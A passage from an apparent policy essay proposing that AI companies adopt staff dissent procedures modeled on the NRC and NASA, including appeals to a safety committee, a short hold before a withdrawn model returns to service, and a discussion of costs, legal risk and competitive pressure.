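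The last appeal should go to someone other than the chief executive. NASA's appeals process ends with the administrator, so it is of little use against his own decisions. Flying reported that in July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the interim administrator a formal dissent about changes the White House was demanding, and complained of a "culture of fear". They were asking him to resist the people who had appointed him. At OpenAI, the natural body to hear the last appeal is the Safety and Security Committee, which can already halt a release. The company would only need to let staff appeal to it without the Compliance team's approval.

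### A hold while someone reviews the objection

Someone who objects before a model returns to service has an advantage over Pruett, whose reactor had permission to keep running. The model is still switched off, so a hold would only keep it off a little longer.

The NRC's timetable would be far too slow for a decision about returning a model to service. A panel of three people who already understand the model could probably read the test results, question both sides and run one more test within ten working days. The chief executive could end the hold early by giving the board a compelling reason in writing, much as NRC managers may sign a contested draft. This would leave the executive in charge but make it harder to quietly ignore an objection.

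OpenAI already expects staff to pause an experiment after the most severe monitoring alerts, unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. A company that pauses work in response to an automated alert could reasonably do the same when a safety researcher who has seen the evidence objects. Anthropic's noncompliance reports do not trigger such a pause.

Other parts of the procedure also have supporters. The Right to Warn signatories wanted an independent organisation to hear concerns, and David Robinson called for nuclear-style safeguards.

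### What it would cost

The most obvious drawback of an objection process is the staff time it takes. Harrison found that NRC employees who filed objections complained mainly that the process was ineffective, while the managers who decided their cases complained mainly about the hours it took. The agency's records confirmed that cases were slow. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) argued that the agency must hear differing views without letting them take up disproportionate resources. This would be harder for an AI company, because the few people qualified to judge an objection are often the ones building or testing the next model.

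The NRC has thousands of employees but receives only a handful of DPOs a year, which suggests that staff would not object to everything, though fear of punishment may explain some of that restraint. Executives who might still worry about too many objections could reject repeated ones that contain no significant new information, as the NRC does, and use NASA's test to exclude people who merely prefer another option. They could also limit holds to models the company had withdrawn for dangerous behaviour, so that nobody could use a hold to delay an ordinary product launch.

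A written dissent also creates a legal risk for the company. If the model later causes harm, lawyers for the victims or the state will ask for the document and use it to show that executives knew about the danger. Some companies would therefore discourage staff from writing anything down. But executives who expect a court to read their reply have good reason to think carefully before writing it.

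Competition is the biggest difference between these agencies and an AI company. A company that waits ten days for its best coding model while a panel deliberates may lose customers to a competitor, a risk the NRC doesn't face. The disadvantage would shrink if the leading companies all agreed to the same rule or a state required it. An executive who thinks ten days is too long could still adopt the written dissent and written reply, which need not delay the model.
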